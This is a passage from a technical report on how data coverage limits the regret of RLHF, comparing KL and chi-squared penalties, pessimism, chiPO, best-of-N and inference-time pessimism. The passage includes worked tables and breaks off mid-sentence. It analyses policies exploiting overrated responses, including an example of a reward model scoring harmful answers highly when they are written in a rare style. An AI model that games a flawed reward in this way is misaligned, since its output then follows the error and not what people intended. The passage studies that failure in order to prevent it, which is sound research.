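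$$\mathbb E_{\pi}|e|=\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[w\,|e|\big]\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^2]}\;=\;\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

The last step uses $\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w^2]=\mathbb E_\pi[w]$, which is the average coverage coefficient $C$. If $\pi$ can produce a response that the reference policy never produces, $C$ is infinite.

The two sides are equal when $|e|$ is proportional to $w$, which means the model's error is largest on the responses whose probability the policy has raised most. This is a realistic danger because optimisation raises the probability of responses that the model overrates.

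### Three measures of distance from the data

| Measure | Definition | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform coefficient $C_\infty$ | Largest value of $w$ | $\mathbb E_\pi[e^2]\le C_\infty\,\varepsilon^2$ |
| Average coefficient $C$ | $\mathbb E_\pi[w]$ | $\mathbb E_\pi\lvert e\rvert\le\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$ |
| KL divergence | $\mathbb E_\pi[\log w]$ | Nothing in terms of $\varepsilon^2$ alone |

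Jiang and Xie use the guarantee in the first row, which bounds the squared error under the new policy and so is stronger than a bound on the mean error. The measures always satisfy $e^{\mathrm{KL}}\le C\le C_\infty$. The chi-squared divergence $\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[(w-1)^2]$ equals $C-1$, so a penalty on it is a penalty on poor average coverage. (Huang, Block and colleagues define the divergence as half this amount.)

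Suppose the reference policy produces a certain response with probability one in a million. A new policy produces it with probability 1% and scales down the probabilities of all other responses by the same factor. The KL divergence is only 0.08, but $C$ is 101 and $C_\infty$ is 10,000. If the reward model is wrong by 10 on that response and exact on all others, its root-mean-square error is 0.01 under the reference policy. Its mean error under the new policy is 0.1, and the transfer inequality bounds it by 0.1005. Its root-mean-square error under the new policy is 1, which equals the bound from $C_\infty$.

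The next table keeps the policy's probability at 1% and makes the response rarer in the data.

| Probability under reference policy | KL | $C$ | $C_\infty$ | Largest mean error if $\varepsilon=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 0.014 | 1.08 | 10 | 0.010 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.082 | 101 | 10,000 | 0.10 |
| $10^{-9}$ | 0.15 | 100,000 | $10^7$ | 3.2 |
| $10^{-12}$ | 0.22 | $10^8$ | $10^{10}$ | 100 |

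From the second row to the last, the KL divergence grows less than threefold, while $C$ grows about a millionfold. A small KL divergence is therefore weak evidence of good coverage.

KL is more useful if the errors are bounded. When they are at most $R_{\max}$, Pinsker's inequality gives $\mathbb E_\pi|e|\le\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}|e|+R_{\max}\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. In the one-in-a-million example, with a range of 10, the second term is 2.0, about twenty times the actual mean error. More data cannot reduce that term, whereas $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ shrinks to zero as the reward model improves.

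### Low temperatures and long responses

The density ratio of the regularised policy to the reference policy is proportional to $e^{\hat r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. If the estimated rewards are normally distributed under the reference policy with standard deviation 1, then $\mathrm{KL}=1/(2\beta^2)$ and $C=e^{1/\beta^2}$.

| $\beta$ | KL | $C$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
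| 1/2 | 2 | 55 |
| 1/3 | 4.5 | 8,100 |
| 1/4 | 8 | 8.9 million |

$C_\infty$ is infinite in every row because a normal distribution has no largest value. Huang, Block and colleagues point out that policies of this exponential form can have an exponentially large $C_\infty$ even when $C$ is small.

Length has a similar effect. A language model generates one token at a time, so the density ratio of a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. A ratio of 1.1 per token gives about 14,000 over 100 tokens. Jiang and Xie note that such a product stays moderate only if each ratio exceeds 1 by no more than about one over the length. For 100 tokens, that limit is a ratio of about 1.01, which gives a product of 2.7.

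If the tokens are independent, the average coefficient also multiplies across tokens, while KL divergence adds. For example, if each of 1,000 tokens has an average coefficient of 1.01, the whole response has an average coefficient of about 21,000 and a KL divergence of about 5.

Rewards for single steps can avoid this growth. In an example from Jiang and Xie, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions in an unchanging situation. The data come from random choices, and the policy being judged always takes the first action. Over 30 steps, the density ratio for the whole sequence is $2^{30}$, or about a billion. The ratio for a single step is only 2, and that is enough if the total reward is the sum of the rewards for each step. A reward model that gives one score to a whole response does not provide these separate rewards.

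### Coverage in feature directions

The transfer inequality allows any pattern of errors. If the reward has a known form, many patterns are impossible and weaker coverage is enough. Suppose that both the true and the fitted reward are linear in features $\phi(x,y)$. The error is then $u^\top\phi$ for some vector $u$. Let $\Sigma=\mathbb E_{\text{data}}[\phi\phi^\top]$ and let $\bar\phi_\pi$ be the average feature vector under $\pi$. Cauchy–Schwarz now gives

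$$\big|\mathbb E_\pi[e]\big|=|u^\top\bar\phi_\pi|\;\le\;\sqrt{\bar\phi_\pi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\bar\phi_\pi}\;\sqrt{\varepsilon^2}.$$

This bounds the error in a policy's average reward, as the regret argument requires. Jiang and Xie stress that the data need to cover only one direction, the policy's average feature vector. To bound the squared error under the policy, the data must cover every direction that the policy's responses use.

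For example, let the two features record whether an answer is correct and whether it is polite. The data contain correct but rude answers, $(1,0)$, and polite but wrong ones, $(0,1)$. The policy always gives correct and polite answers, $(1,1)$, which never occur in the data.

| Share of correct but rude answers | Share of polite but wrong answers | Density-ratio coefficient | Feature coefficient |
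|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Infinite | 4 |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | Infinite | 10,001 |
| 100% | 0% | Infinite | Infinite |

In the first row, the model can predict the reward of an unseen combination by adding up its estimates for the parts. The second row shows why it is not enough for every direction to appear in the data. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) makes the same point about comparisons: even if the reference policy gives every response positive probability, small eigenvalues of the covariance matrix can make the guarantee weak. For the last row, *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) states that if the pool of available data lacks a feature direction that the optimal policy uses, no strategy for choosing which items to label can recover it.

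Li and colleagues acknowledge that strict feature coverage often fails in practice, so they bound the learned policy's regret instead of trying to recover the true reward's parameters exactly.

For a general function class, the coefficient is the largest value of $(\mathbb E_\pi[e])^2/\mathbb E_{\text{data}}[e^2]$ over all errors $e$ that the class allows. If the class allows every function, the coefficient equals $C$. A flexible network may come close to allowing every function. The gain from features also depends on realisability, since the calculation above would be invalid if the true reward included a bonus for answers that are both correct and polite.

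### Connected comparisons

Comparison data can include every response many times without showing which is best. Suppose raters compare A with B and C with D, equally often. Each response makes up a quarter of the data, so no policy has a density ratio above 4. But adding 5 to the rewards of both A and B changes no predicted verdict, so the data cannot show whether A is better than C.

To avoid this, the graph of comparisons must be connected, so that a chain of compared pairs links any two responses. The strength of the connection matters too. Let $\mu_i$ be the share of comparisons devoted to pair $i$, and $e_i$ the error in its fitted reward gap. Along a chain of pairs the errors add up, and by Cauchy–Schwarz

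$$\Big(\sum_i e_i\Big)^2\;\le\;\sum_i\frac1{\mu_i}\;\cdot\;\sum_i\mu_i e_i^2.$$

The last sum is at most the mean squared error over all comparisons, so $\sum_i 1/\mu_i$ acts as a coverage coefficient. If several chains of comparisons connect two responses, the coefficient is the electrical resistance between them in a network where pair $i$ has resistance $1/\mu_i$. If raters compare only neighbours in a chain of ten responses, and compare each pair equally often, the coefficient for the two ends is $9\times9=81$. If they compare all 45 pairs equally often, it is 9 for any two responses.

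When both responses in each comparison are independent draws from the reference policy, every pair has some chance of appearing, so density ratios are enough to measure coverage. The natural error measure is the variance of $e$ for each prompt, since constants cancel in each comparison. The same argument as before bounds the error in a policy's advantage over the reference policy by $\sqrt{(C-1)\,\mathrm{Var}(e)}$.

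In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) use this centred error for numerical scores too. They study datasets with several scored responses per prompt and derive bounds on regret from bounds on the centred error.

### Coverage of prompts

Collecting more responses to the same prompts does not replace collecting more prompts. One method that Lee and colleagues analyse fits the differences between scores for the same prompt. The bound on its centred squared error has one term that shrinks as the number of prompts grows and another that shrinks as the total number of scores grows. If scores and candidate functions lie in $[-1,1]$, the noise variance is 1/4, there are a million candidates and $\delta=0.05$, then the bound is 0.12 for 10,000 scores spread over 5,000 prompts. For the same number of scores spread over 100 prompts, it is 3.3, which is little help because the error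 cannot exceed 4 anyway.

The mix of prompts can also change after training. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* shows that the overall coefficient is at most the prompt coefficient times the largest response coefficient for any prompt. (The paper's own coefficients are the square roots of the ones used here.) If coding prompts make up 5% of the training data but 50% of later use, the prompt coefficient is 5.3. If the largest response coefficient is 101, the overall coefficient is at most about 530.

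### Every policy or one good policy

The regret bound depends on how well the data cover both the learned policy $\hat\pi$ and the comparison policy $\pi^*$. Because $\hat\pi$ is not known before training, the simplest proofs require coverage of every policy that training could produce. The coverage coefficient in these proofs is the largest $C$ over the set of available policies.

For one prompt and all possible policies, this largest value is one divided by the probability of the rarest response. In the earlier example with three responses, a policy that always gives the best answer, A, has a coefficient of 1.7. A policy that always gives C, the rarest response, has a coefficient of 100, so covering all policies requires a coefficient about 60 times larger than covering the best one. According to *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the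 data distribution* (2026), DPO and other methods prone to overoptimisation depend on all-policy coverage. They effectively need data on responses that a good policy would never give.

In some problems, no choice of data can cover every policy well. Jiang and Xie describe a decision tree in which each path is a separate policy. With two choices at each of 30 steps, there are about a billion paths. Their probabilities in the data sum to one, so at least one path has a probability of at most one in a billion, which gives its policy a coverage coefficient of at least a billion.

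Coverage can be easier to achieve when the reward has a known structure or the set of policies is restricted. If the reward is linear in $d$ features, a theorem of Kiefer and Wolfowitz implies that some data distribution covers every policy with a feature coefficient of at most $d$. If estimated rewards lie in $[0,1]$, a KL penalty with $\beta=0.1$ keeps every density ratio below $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, no matter how rare some responses are.

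Pessimistic methods, which lower their estimates where data are thin, need the data to cover only the comparison policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits Rashidinejad and colleagues with proving that a finite density ratio for the optimal policy is both necessary and sufficient for learning a near-optimal policy from fixed data.

### Why coverage is necessary

A better proof cannot remove the factor $\sqrt C$ from the general guarantee. Huang, Block and colleagues consider an algorithm that knows the reference policy and a reward model with mean squared error at most $\varepsilon^2$. Choose any number $C$ between 16 and the largest coefficient of any policy. They prove that, for some true reward, some such reward model and some comparison policy with a coefficient of at most $C$,

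$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\tfrac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

The proof gives the algorithm an uninformative reward model and then chooses the truth to make its decision look bad.

1. Let the reward model give every response a reward of zero. The algorithm has to settle on some policy $\hat\pi$ without learning anything about the true reward.
2. For a given comparison policy $\pi^*$, let the true reward be proportional to $(\pi^*-\hat\pi)/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, scaled so that the mean squared error is $\varepsilon^2$. The regret is then $\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_y(\pi^*-\hat\pi)^2/\pi_{\text{ref}}}$.
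3. If $\hat\pi$ has a coefficient above $C/8$, take the reference policy as $\pi^*$. The sum is more than $C/8-1$, which is at least $C/16$.
4. Otherwise, mix the reference policy with the worst-covered policy so that the result has a coefficient between $C/2$ and $C$, and take this mixture as $\pi^*$. The sum is then at least $C/8$.

The algorithm can therefore do poorly whether it strays from the data or stays close to them. The construction does not keep the true reward within a fixed range, and $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ can exceed any such range.

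A simpler example gives the same kind of bound for rewards in $[0,1]$. Suppose one response has probability $q$ under the reference policy and a true reward of either 0 or 1, while all others have reward 1/2. The reward model estimates 1/2 for every response, so $\varepsilon^2=q/4$. If the algorithm gives the rare response probability at least 1/2, it loses at least 1/4 when that response's reward is 0, and if it gives a lower probability, it loses at least 1/4 when the reward is 1. A policy that always gives the rare response has $C=1/q$, so the loss is at least $\tfrac12\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$.

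Coverage also limits how soon learning can begin. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) cites proofs that, in the worst case, any learner that starts from the reference policy needs roughly as many samples as the target policy's coverage coefficient to find a reward-maximising policy. For example, if only one response is good and the reference policy produces it once in a million samples, the learner needs about a million samples to find it.

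### Low training error without low regret

In an online summary of their conference paper, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) ask which data distributions make a reward model safe to optimise. They measure the model's error as its average absolute error on the data, divided by the reward range. They scale regret from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. A data distribution is safe for an error level $\epsilon$ and a regret limit $L$ if optimising any reward model with error at most $\epsilon$ gives a policy with regret below $L$.

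Their positive result is that if every response has positive probability in the data, a small enough $\epsilon$ makes the distribution safe. For one prompt and a single step, it is enough that

$$\epsilon\;<\;\frac{L}{\sqrt2}\,\min_y D(y),$$

where $D(y)$ is the probability of response $y$ in the data. They also prove that this condition is tight up to a factor of $\sqrt2$. With $L=0.1$ and a rarest response of probability one in a million, the error must be below 0.00000007 of the reward range. Since $1/\min_y D(y)$ is the all-policy coefficient, this is the earlier coverage requirement in another form.

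The negative results fix $\epsilon$ and $L$ in advance:

- **One rare bad policy.** If some policy has regret of at least $L$ and its responses have total probability below $\epsilon$ in the data, the distribution is unsafe. A reward model can be exact everywhere else and give those responses the highest reward. Its average error stays below $\epsilon$, but the bad policy is now optimal.
- **Many bad policies.** If at least $1/\epsilon$ such policies exist and no two share a response, every data distribution is unsafe. The probabilities of their responses sum to at most one, so some policy must be rare. For $\epsilon=0.01$, a hundred policies are enough.
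- **A KL penalty.** The data can still be unsafe for RLHF if, for every prompt, the reference policy gives a sufficiently small probability to some bad response.

Fluri and colleagues imagine a chatbot whose reward model penalises harmful answers in ordinary text. The same answers with a cat emoji in place of every space are so rare in the data that a high reward for them would barely affect the training error. Because there are many such styles, Fluri and colleagues consider the second condition plausible.

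The result for RLHF depends on the reward model giving rare responses estimates high enough to overcome the penalty. Bounding the model's output limits how much the policy can favour these responses. With estimates in $[0,1]$ and $\beta=0.1$, the regularised policy can raise the probability of a group of responses from one in a million to at most 2.2%. Without a penalty, the bound offers no such protection, because the highest allowed estimate is enough for the policy to choose a response, however rare it was.

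These worst-case results prove that a bad reward model with low error exists, but do not estimate how likely training is to find it. For instance, a network that has learned to penalise harmful answers in twenty languages may well penalise them in another. Fluri and colleagues accept this limitation and call their results weak evidence that current techniques are not mature enough for high-stakes use. For optimisation without a penalty, they also derive an exact test, a set of linear inequalities that the data distribution must satisfy, but writing them down requires knowing the true reward.

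### Density ratios with no upper limit

A finite $C$ is enough to control the mean error even when $C_\infty$ is infinite, but squared error is harder to transfer. In *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios*, Xu, Yu and Huang (2025) study squared error under covariate shift, where the frequency of inputs changes but the correct answer for each input does not.

In one of their examples, the data have density $e^{-x}$ on the positive numbers and the new inputs have density $xe^{-x}$. The density ratio is $x$, which is unbounded, but $C$ is only 2. We can bound the new squared error by splitting the inputs at a threshold that grows with the logarithm of the sample size $N$. For 10,000 samples, the threshold could be $2\log N=18.4$. Below it, the shift multiplies the squared error by at most 18.4. New inputs exceed it with probability $2\times10^{-7}$, so if errors are at most 1, those inputs add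 at most $2\times10^{-7}$ to the new squared error.

Xu and colleagues prove versions of this argument for progressively heavier tails. Besides the conditions below, they assume the true function has enough finite moments and the estimator is bounded for each sample size. Each bound also has a remainder of about $1/N$.

| Density ratio under the training distribution | Factor by which squared error can grow |
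|---|---|
| At most $C_\infty$ | $C_\infty$ |
| Tail no heavier than exponential | A multiple of $\log N$ |
| Finite second moment, and growth like the $m$-th power of the input, whose tail is at most exponential | A multiple of $(\log N)^m$ |
| Finite second moment, and exponential growth in the input, whose tail is at most that of a normal distribution | A multiple of $e^{c\sqrt{\log N}}$ |

A shift in the mean of a normal distribution belongs in the last row, where the factor grows more slowly than any power of $N$. For a million samples, the factor is 41 if the unknown constant $c$ is 1. When the density ratio has an exponential tail, Xu and colleagues show that a neural network fitted only to the original data, without reweighting, keeps the classical error rate for smooth functions on the new inputs, up to logarithmic factors.

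With moments alone, the exponent gets worse. If errors are at most $R_{\max}$ and $w$ has a finite $p$-th moment for some $p>1$, Hölder's inequality gives

$$\mathbb E_\pi[e^2]\;\le\;R_{\max}^{2/p}\,\big(\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w^p]\big)^{1/p}\,(\varepsilon^2)^{1-1/p}.$$

At $p=2$, the squared error under the new policy is only guaranteed to shrink like $\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon^2$. If $p$ is below 2, $C$ may be infinite, and the bound on the mean error also shrinks more slowly. At $p=1.5$, this bound is of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, so if $\varepsilon^2$ falls like $1/n$, halving it takes 8 times as much data instead of 4.

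Bounded errors allow a guarantee even when the data lack some of the policy's responses altogether. Choose a limit $M\ge1$ and let $\mathcal E_M$ be the total probability that the policy assigns to responses in excess of $M$ times their probability in the data. Huang, Block and colleagues use this quantity to analyse sampling methods. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz to the part within the limit, and the reward range to the excess, gives

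$$\mathbb E_\pi|e|\;\le\;\sqrt{M\varepsilon^2}+R_{\max}\,\mathcal E_M.$$

If a policy gives 1% probability to responses that never occur in the data and otherwise follows the reference policy, $C$ is infinite. But with $M=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and a reward range of 1, the mean error under this policy is at most 0.02.

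## How much coverage each way of using the reward needs

Some ways of using a fitted reward model are safe only if the data cover every policy that training could produce, while others need the data to cover just one good policy. The table lists general guarantees for a reward model with root-mean-square error $\varepsilon$ under the reference policy. Rewards lie in $[0,1]$, and the bounds omit constants and logarithms. $C$ and $C_\infty$ are the average and uniform coverage coefficients of the comparison policy, and $C_{\max}$ is the largest average coefficient of any available policy.

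| Way of using the reward | What the data must cover | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the highest estimate | Every available policy | $\sqrt{C_{\max}\,\varepsilon^2}$ |
| KL penalty | Every available policy | $\sqrt{C_{\max}\,\varepsilon^2}$, plus a bias from the penalty |
| Pessimism or a chi-squared penalty | One good policy, on average | $\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$ |
| Best-of-$N$ with $N$ tuned | One good policy, on average | $(C\,\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$ |
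| Best-of-$N$ with $N$ tuned | One good policy, at every response | $\sqrt{C_\infty\,\varepsilon^2}$ |

The lower bound in the previous section shows that no method can improve on $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ in general. The greedy method, which picks the response with the highest estimated reward, can do far worse. In the example with three responses, $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ is 0.13 for the policy that always gives the best answer, but the greedy method chose the overrated response C and lost 0.8.

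### Pessimism

Pessimism judges each policy by the lowest value that the data allow. In its general form it has three steps:

1. Keep every reward function in the class that fits the data nearly as well as the best one. Under realisability, this set contains the true reward with high probability.
2. For each policy, find its average reward under the least favourable function in the set. With comparison data, measure this relative to the reference policy, which cancels the free constant.
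3. Choose the policy for which this pessimistic value is highest.

Let $V(\pi)$ be the pessimistic value. It never exceeds the true advantage $J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}})$, because the true reward is one of the functions in the set. The chosen policy $\hat\pi$ also has $V(\hat\pi)\ge V(\pi^*)$. Therefore

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\big[J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]-V(\pi^*).$$

The error under $\hat\pi$, the hardest part of the regret to bound, no longer appears. The remaining term is the amount by which pessimism undervalues the comparison policy, which is small if the data cover that policy.

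In the earlier example with two rare responses missing from the data, a policy that always gives the safe response earns 1/2 under both plausible reward functions. A policy that always gives the same rare response earns 0 under one of them, so the pessimistic choice is the safe response.

For linear rewards, the set of plausible parameters is an ellipsoid around the estimate. The pessimistic value is the estimated value minus a multiple of $\sqrt{\bar\phi_\pi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\bar\phi_\pi}$, the square root of the feature coefficient from the previous section. Zhu and colleagues proved a one-policy guarantee for a method of this kind. As Huang, Zhan and colleagues summarise it, the regret falls as $1/\sqrt n$ against every comparison policy at once, with a factor that depends on that policy's coverage and the number of features.

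Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to general function classes. Their method searches for the policy that does best under the worst plausible reward function, and no one knows how to do this efficiently for a large neural network. Huang, Zhan and colleagues raise a similar objection to other pessimistic methods, including one that needs an uncertainty bonus for every response.

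A proposal that needs less computation adds a term to the DPO loss that lowers the loss when the policy keeps the reference policy's responses likely. Its derivation swaps the order of the search, so that the algorithm first picks a reward function and then the best policy for it. The swap is valid if the reward class is convex, meaning it contains every average of its members, but a class of neural networks generally isn't convex. In the example with two rare responses, the swapped search may pick the wrong one of the two functions. Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that the resulting method then has no one-policy guarantee.

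### Why a chi-squared penalty works

A penalty can have the same effect as pessimism if it grows with the possible reward error. The transfer inequality bounds the mean error under a policy by $\sqrt{C(\pi)\,\varepsilon^2}$, so Huang, Zhan and colleagues penalise $C(\pi)$, which is, up to a constant, the chi-squared divergence from the reference policy.

Suppose $\hat\pi$ maximises $\hat J(\pi)-\frac\beta2C(\pi)$. The three-part split of the regret from the start of the report gives

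$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\sqrt{C(\pi^*)\,\varepsilon^2}+\frac\beta2C(\pi^*)+\Big[\sqrt{C(\hat\pi)\,\varepsilon^2}-\frac\beta2C(\hat\pi)\Big].$$

The learned policy's coverage $C(\hat\pi)$ is unknown, but the bracket is at most $\varepsilon^2/(2\beta)$ whatever its value. This is because $\sqrt{C(\hat\pi)\varepsilon^2}$ is at most $\frac\beta2C(\hat\pi)+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}$, since a geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic mean. With $\beta=\varepsilon/\sqrt{C(\pi^*)}$, the whole bound becomes $2\sqrt{C(\pi^*)\,\varepsilon^2}$.

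With a KL penalty, the bracket would be $\sqrt{C(\hat\pi)\,\varepsilon^2}-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi)$. The previous section showed that a policy can have a KL divergence of only 0.22 and an average coefficient of 100 million. The penalty for such a policy is just $0.22\beta$, which is too small to cancel the error.

This shows only that one proof fails. Huang, Zhan and colleagues use an example with two prompts to show that the KL penalty itself fails. The first prompt is the earlier one with two rare responses, and the remaining probability is on a fourth response with reward 0. On the second prompt, the safe response has a small positive reward and every other response has reward 0.

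For every $n$, the data contain neither rare response with probability at least 6%, and the fit may then swap their rewards. With $n=10{,}000$ and a reward of 0.054 for the safe response on the second prompt, the swapped reward model leads to the following losses relative to always giving the safe response.

| Penalty | Weight $\beta$ | Probability of the bad rare response | Loss on first prompt | Loss on second prompt | Average loss |
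|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.01 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.0002 | 0.25 |
| KL | 0.05 | 69% | 0.34 | 0.014 | 0.18 |
| KL | 0.1 | 1.5% | 0.011 | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| KL | 0.3 | 0.04% | 0.080 | 0.025 | 0.052 |
| Chi-squared | 0.01 | 0.26% | 0.0013 | 0 | 0.0007 |

A weak KL penalty lets the policy favour the overrated response, and a strong one keeps it from using what the reward model gets right. No KL weight does noticeably better than 0.015 here. In the corresponding examples for larger $n$, the loss at the best KL weight shrinks only like $1/\log n$, whereas the loss with the chi-squared penalty shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. The construction assumes that the fit breaks a tie the wrong way.

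With rewards in $[0,1]$, the chi-squared penalty lets the policy multiply a response's probability by at most $1+1/\beta$, while the KL penalty lets it multiply that probability by nearly $e^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta=0.1$, those limits are 11 and about 22,000.

The example also shows DPO lowering the probability of preferred responses in its training data, as it often does. At a KL weight of 0.05, the probability of the safe response to the first prompt falls from 50% to 31%, because probability moves to a response that isn't in the data.

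### One changed line in DPO

Huang, Zhan and colleagues turn the chi-squared penalty into a training method, $\chi$PO. DPO uses $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as its implicit reward. $\chi$PO replaces this with

$$\beta\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}+\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)$$

and clips the difference between the two responses to $\pm2R_{\max}$. The ratio comes from the chi-squared penalty. The logarithm comes from a KL penalty, which keeps every probability above zero so that the reward can still be written in terms of the policy. Any positive weight on the logarithm up to 1 gives the same guarantee.

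The guarantee assumes that the policy class contains the optimal policy under this mixed penalty and that implicit rewards differ by at most $V_{\max}$. With a suitable $\beta$, the regret bound then matches the main term of the guarantee quoted at the start of the report, except that $V_{\max}$ replaces the first $R_{\max}$ and the policy class replaces the reward class. Choosing that $\beta$ requires knowing $C$. Choosing $\beta$ without using $C$ replaces $\sqrt C$ with $C$ in the bound, which makes it ten times larger when $C = 100$.

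In a test on summarising Reddit posts, GPT-4o compared summaries from a trained 1-billion-parameter model with a baseline. The table shows win rates averaged over three runs.

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | $\chi$PO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

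In the first row, which uses the usual setting, the difference between $\chi$PO and DPO is within the noise. $\chi$PO degrades much less than DPO under a weak penalty and long training, but its win rate still drops to 48% in the third row. The same $\beta$ also penalises departures from the reference policy more heavily in $\chi$PO than in DPO, so the two policies compared at the same $\beta$ are not equally cautious.

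The one-policy guarantee depends on the existence of a true reward. For the general preference model, where preferences may form cycles, Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have one. They construct two problems in which the data cover an equilibrium policy with a uniform coefficient of at most 2. Any algorithm still has an expected error of at least 1/8 on one of them, however large the dataset. (The error measures how exploitable the learned policy is, on a scale where preferences run from −1 to 1.)

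### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-$N$ selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of $N$ responses from the reference policy, needs no further training. (The capital $N$ distinguishes the number of candidates from $n$, the number of training comparisons.) Huang, Block and colleagues prove that if $N$ is at least a constant times $C\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)$, the regret is of order

$$R_{\max}\,\frac{C\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{N}\;+\;\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}.$$

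Best-of-$N$ can return a response only if one of the $N$ draws produces it. It therefore returns any given response with probability at most $N$ times the reference probability, so its average coverage coefficient is at most $N$. The transfer inequality then bounds the reward error by $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$, which is the second term.

The first term is the risk that none of the candidates is good enough. If the comparison policy never gives a response more than $M$ times its reference probability, one could imitate that policy by accepting each draw from the reference policy with probability proportional to its density ratio. This accepts one draw in $M$ on average, so it rejects all $N$ draws with probability about $e^{-N/M}$. Best-of-$N$ gets at least as high an estimated reward, since it takes the top candidate from the same batch.

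The proof excludes responses whose density ratio exceeds $M$. By Markov's inequality, the comparison policy assigns them at most $C/M$ of its probability. Setting $M$ to $N$ divided by the logarithm gives the first term.

With $R_{\max}=1$, $C=2$ and a root-mean-square error of 0.05, the two terms are as follows, before the hidden constant.

| $N$ | Risk of no good candidate | Reward error | Sum |
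|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.76 |
| 25 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 400 | 0.015 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

Beyond $N=400$ the error term exceeds the whole reward range and the bound is useless.

In the worst case, the loss does grow with $\sqrt N$. Suppose nearly every response has a true and estimated reward of 0.5, but one response with probability 1% has a true reward of 0 and an estimate just above 0.5. The root-mean-square error is 0.05. Best-of-100 draws the bad response at least once with probability 63%, and then returns it, for an average loss of 0.32. Sampling once from the reference policy loses only 0.005 on average. Huang, Block and colleagues prove a general lower bound of order $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$, up to logarithms, even for comparison policies that the data cover well. An error must be suitably rare for the given $N$ to cause this loss, so the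 loss on any one prompt need not grow with $\sqrt N$.

Tuning $N$ to balance the two terms gives regret of order $(R_{\max}C\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$, up to logarithms. Best-of-$N$ provably can't improve on this exponent, because for every $N$ there is a problem with good average coverage and regret of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. Reducing the reward model's error $\varepsilon$ by a factor of 100 therefore reduces the worst-case regret by a factor of only about 22, compared with 100 for the best possible method.

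This happens because raising $N$ produces better candidates but also loosens the only limit on how far the method can move from the reference policy.

The conflict is milder under uniform coverage. If $N$ is at least the comparison policy's uniform coefficient $C_\infty$, the bound becomes

$$R_{\max}\,e^{-N/C_\infty}+\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}.$$

The first term now falls exponentially in $N$, so $N$ can stay small. For $C_\infty=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, six candidates give a total of 0.17 instead of 0.49. Tuning $N$ gives the regret the best possible rate in $\varepsilon$, up to a logarithmic factor.

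Tasks with right and wrong answers naturally meet this condition. If the reference policy is correct 20% of the time, the policy that samples only its correct answers gives each of them five times its reference probability, so the average and uniform coefficients are both 5.

### InferenceTimePessimism

Huang, Block and colleagues propose a sampling method that separates the two jobs. It approximates the chi-squared policy without training anything, using one parameter for the number of samples and another, $\beta$, for caution. The algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, works like this:

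1. Draw $N$ responses from the reference policy and score them with the reward model.
2. Find the threshold $\lambda$ at which the average of $\max(0,\hat r-\lambda)/\beta$ over these responses equals 1.
3. Give every response the weight $w=\max(0,\hat r-\lambda)/\beta$. This estimates how many times more likely the chi-squared policy is to give it than the reference policy is. No weight can exceed $M=(R_{\max}-\lambda)/\beta$.
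4. Draw new responses one at a time, accept each with probability $w/M$, and return the first accepted. If $N$ draws all fail, return one more draw without a test.

For the three-response prompt, the estimates for A, B and C were 0.8, 0.5 and 1.0, and C's true reward was 0. With $\beta=0.1$ and many samples, the threshold is 0.64. The algorithm never accepts B, accepts A 45% of the time and always accepts C. But C makes up only 1% of the draws, so it is the final answer 3.6% of the time. The average true reward is 0.771.

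| Method | Setting | Probability of C | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-$N$ | $N=4$ | 3.9% | 0.762 |
| Best-of-$N$ | $N=10$ | 9.6% | 0.724 |
| Best-of-$N$ | $N=100$ | 63% | 0.293 |
| InferenceTimePessimism | $\beta=0.1$, large $N$ | 3.6% | 0.771 |
| InferenceTimePessimism | $\beta=0.01$, large $N$ | 21% | 0.630 |

More samples do not make InferenceTimePessimism greedier, because each draw faces the same acceptance test. Once $N$ is at least of order $R_{\max}/\beta$, up to logarithms, its regret is of order

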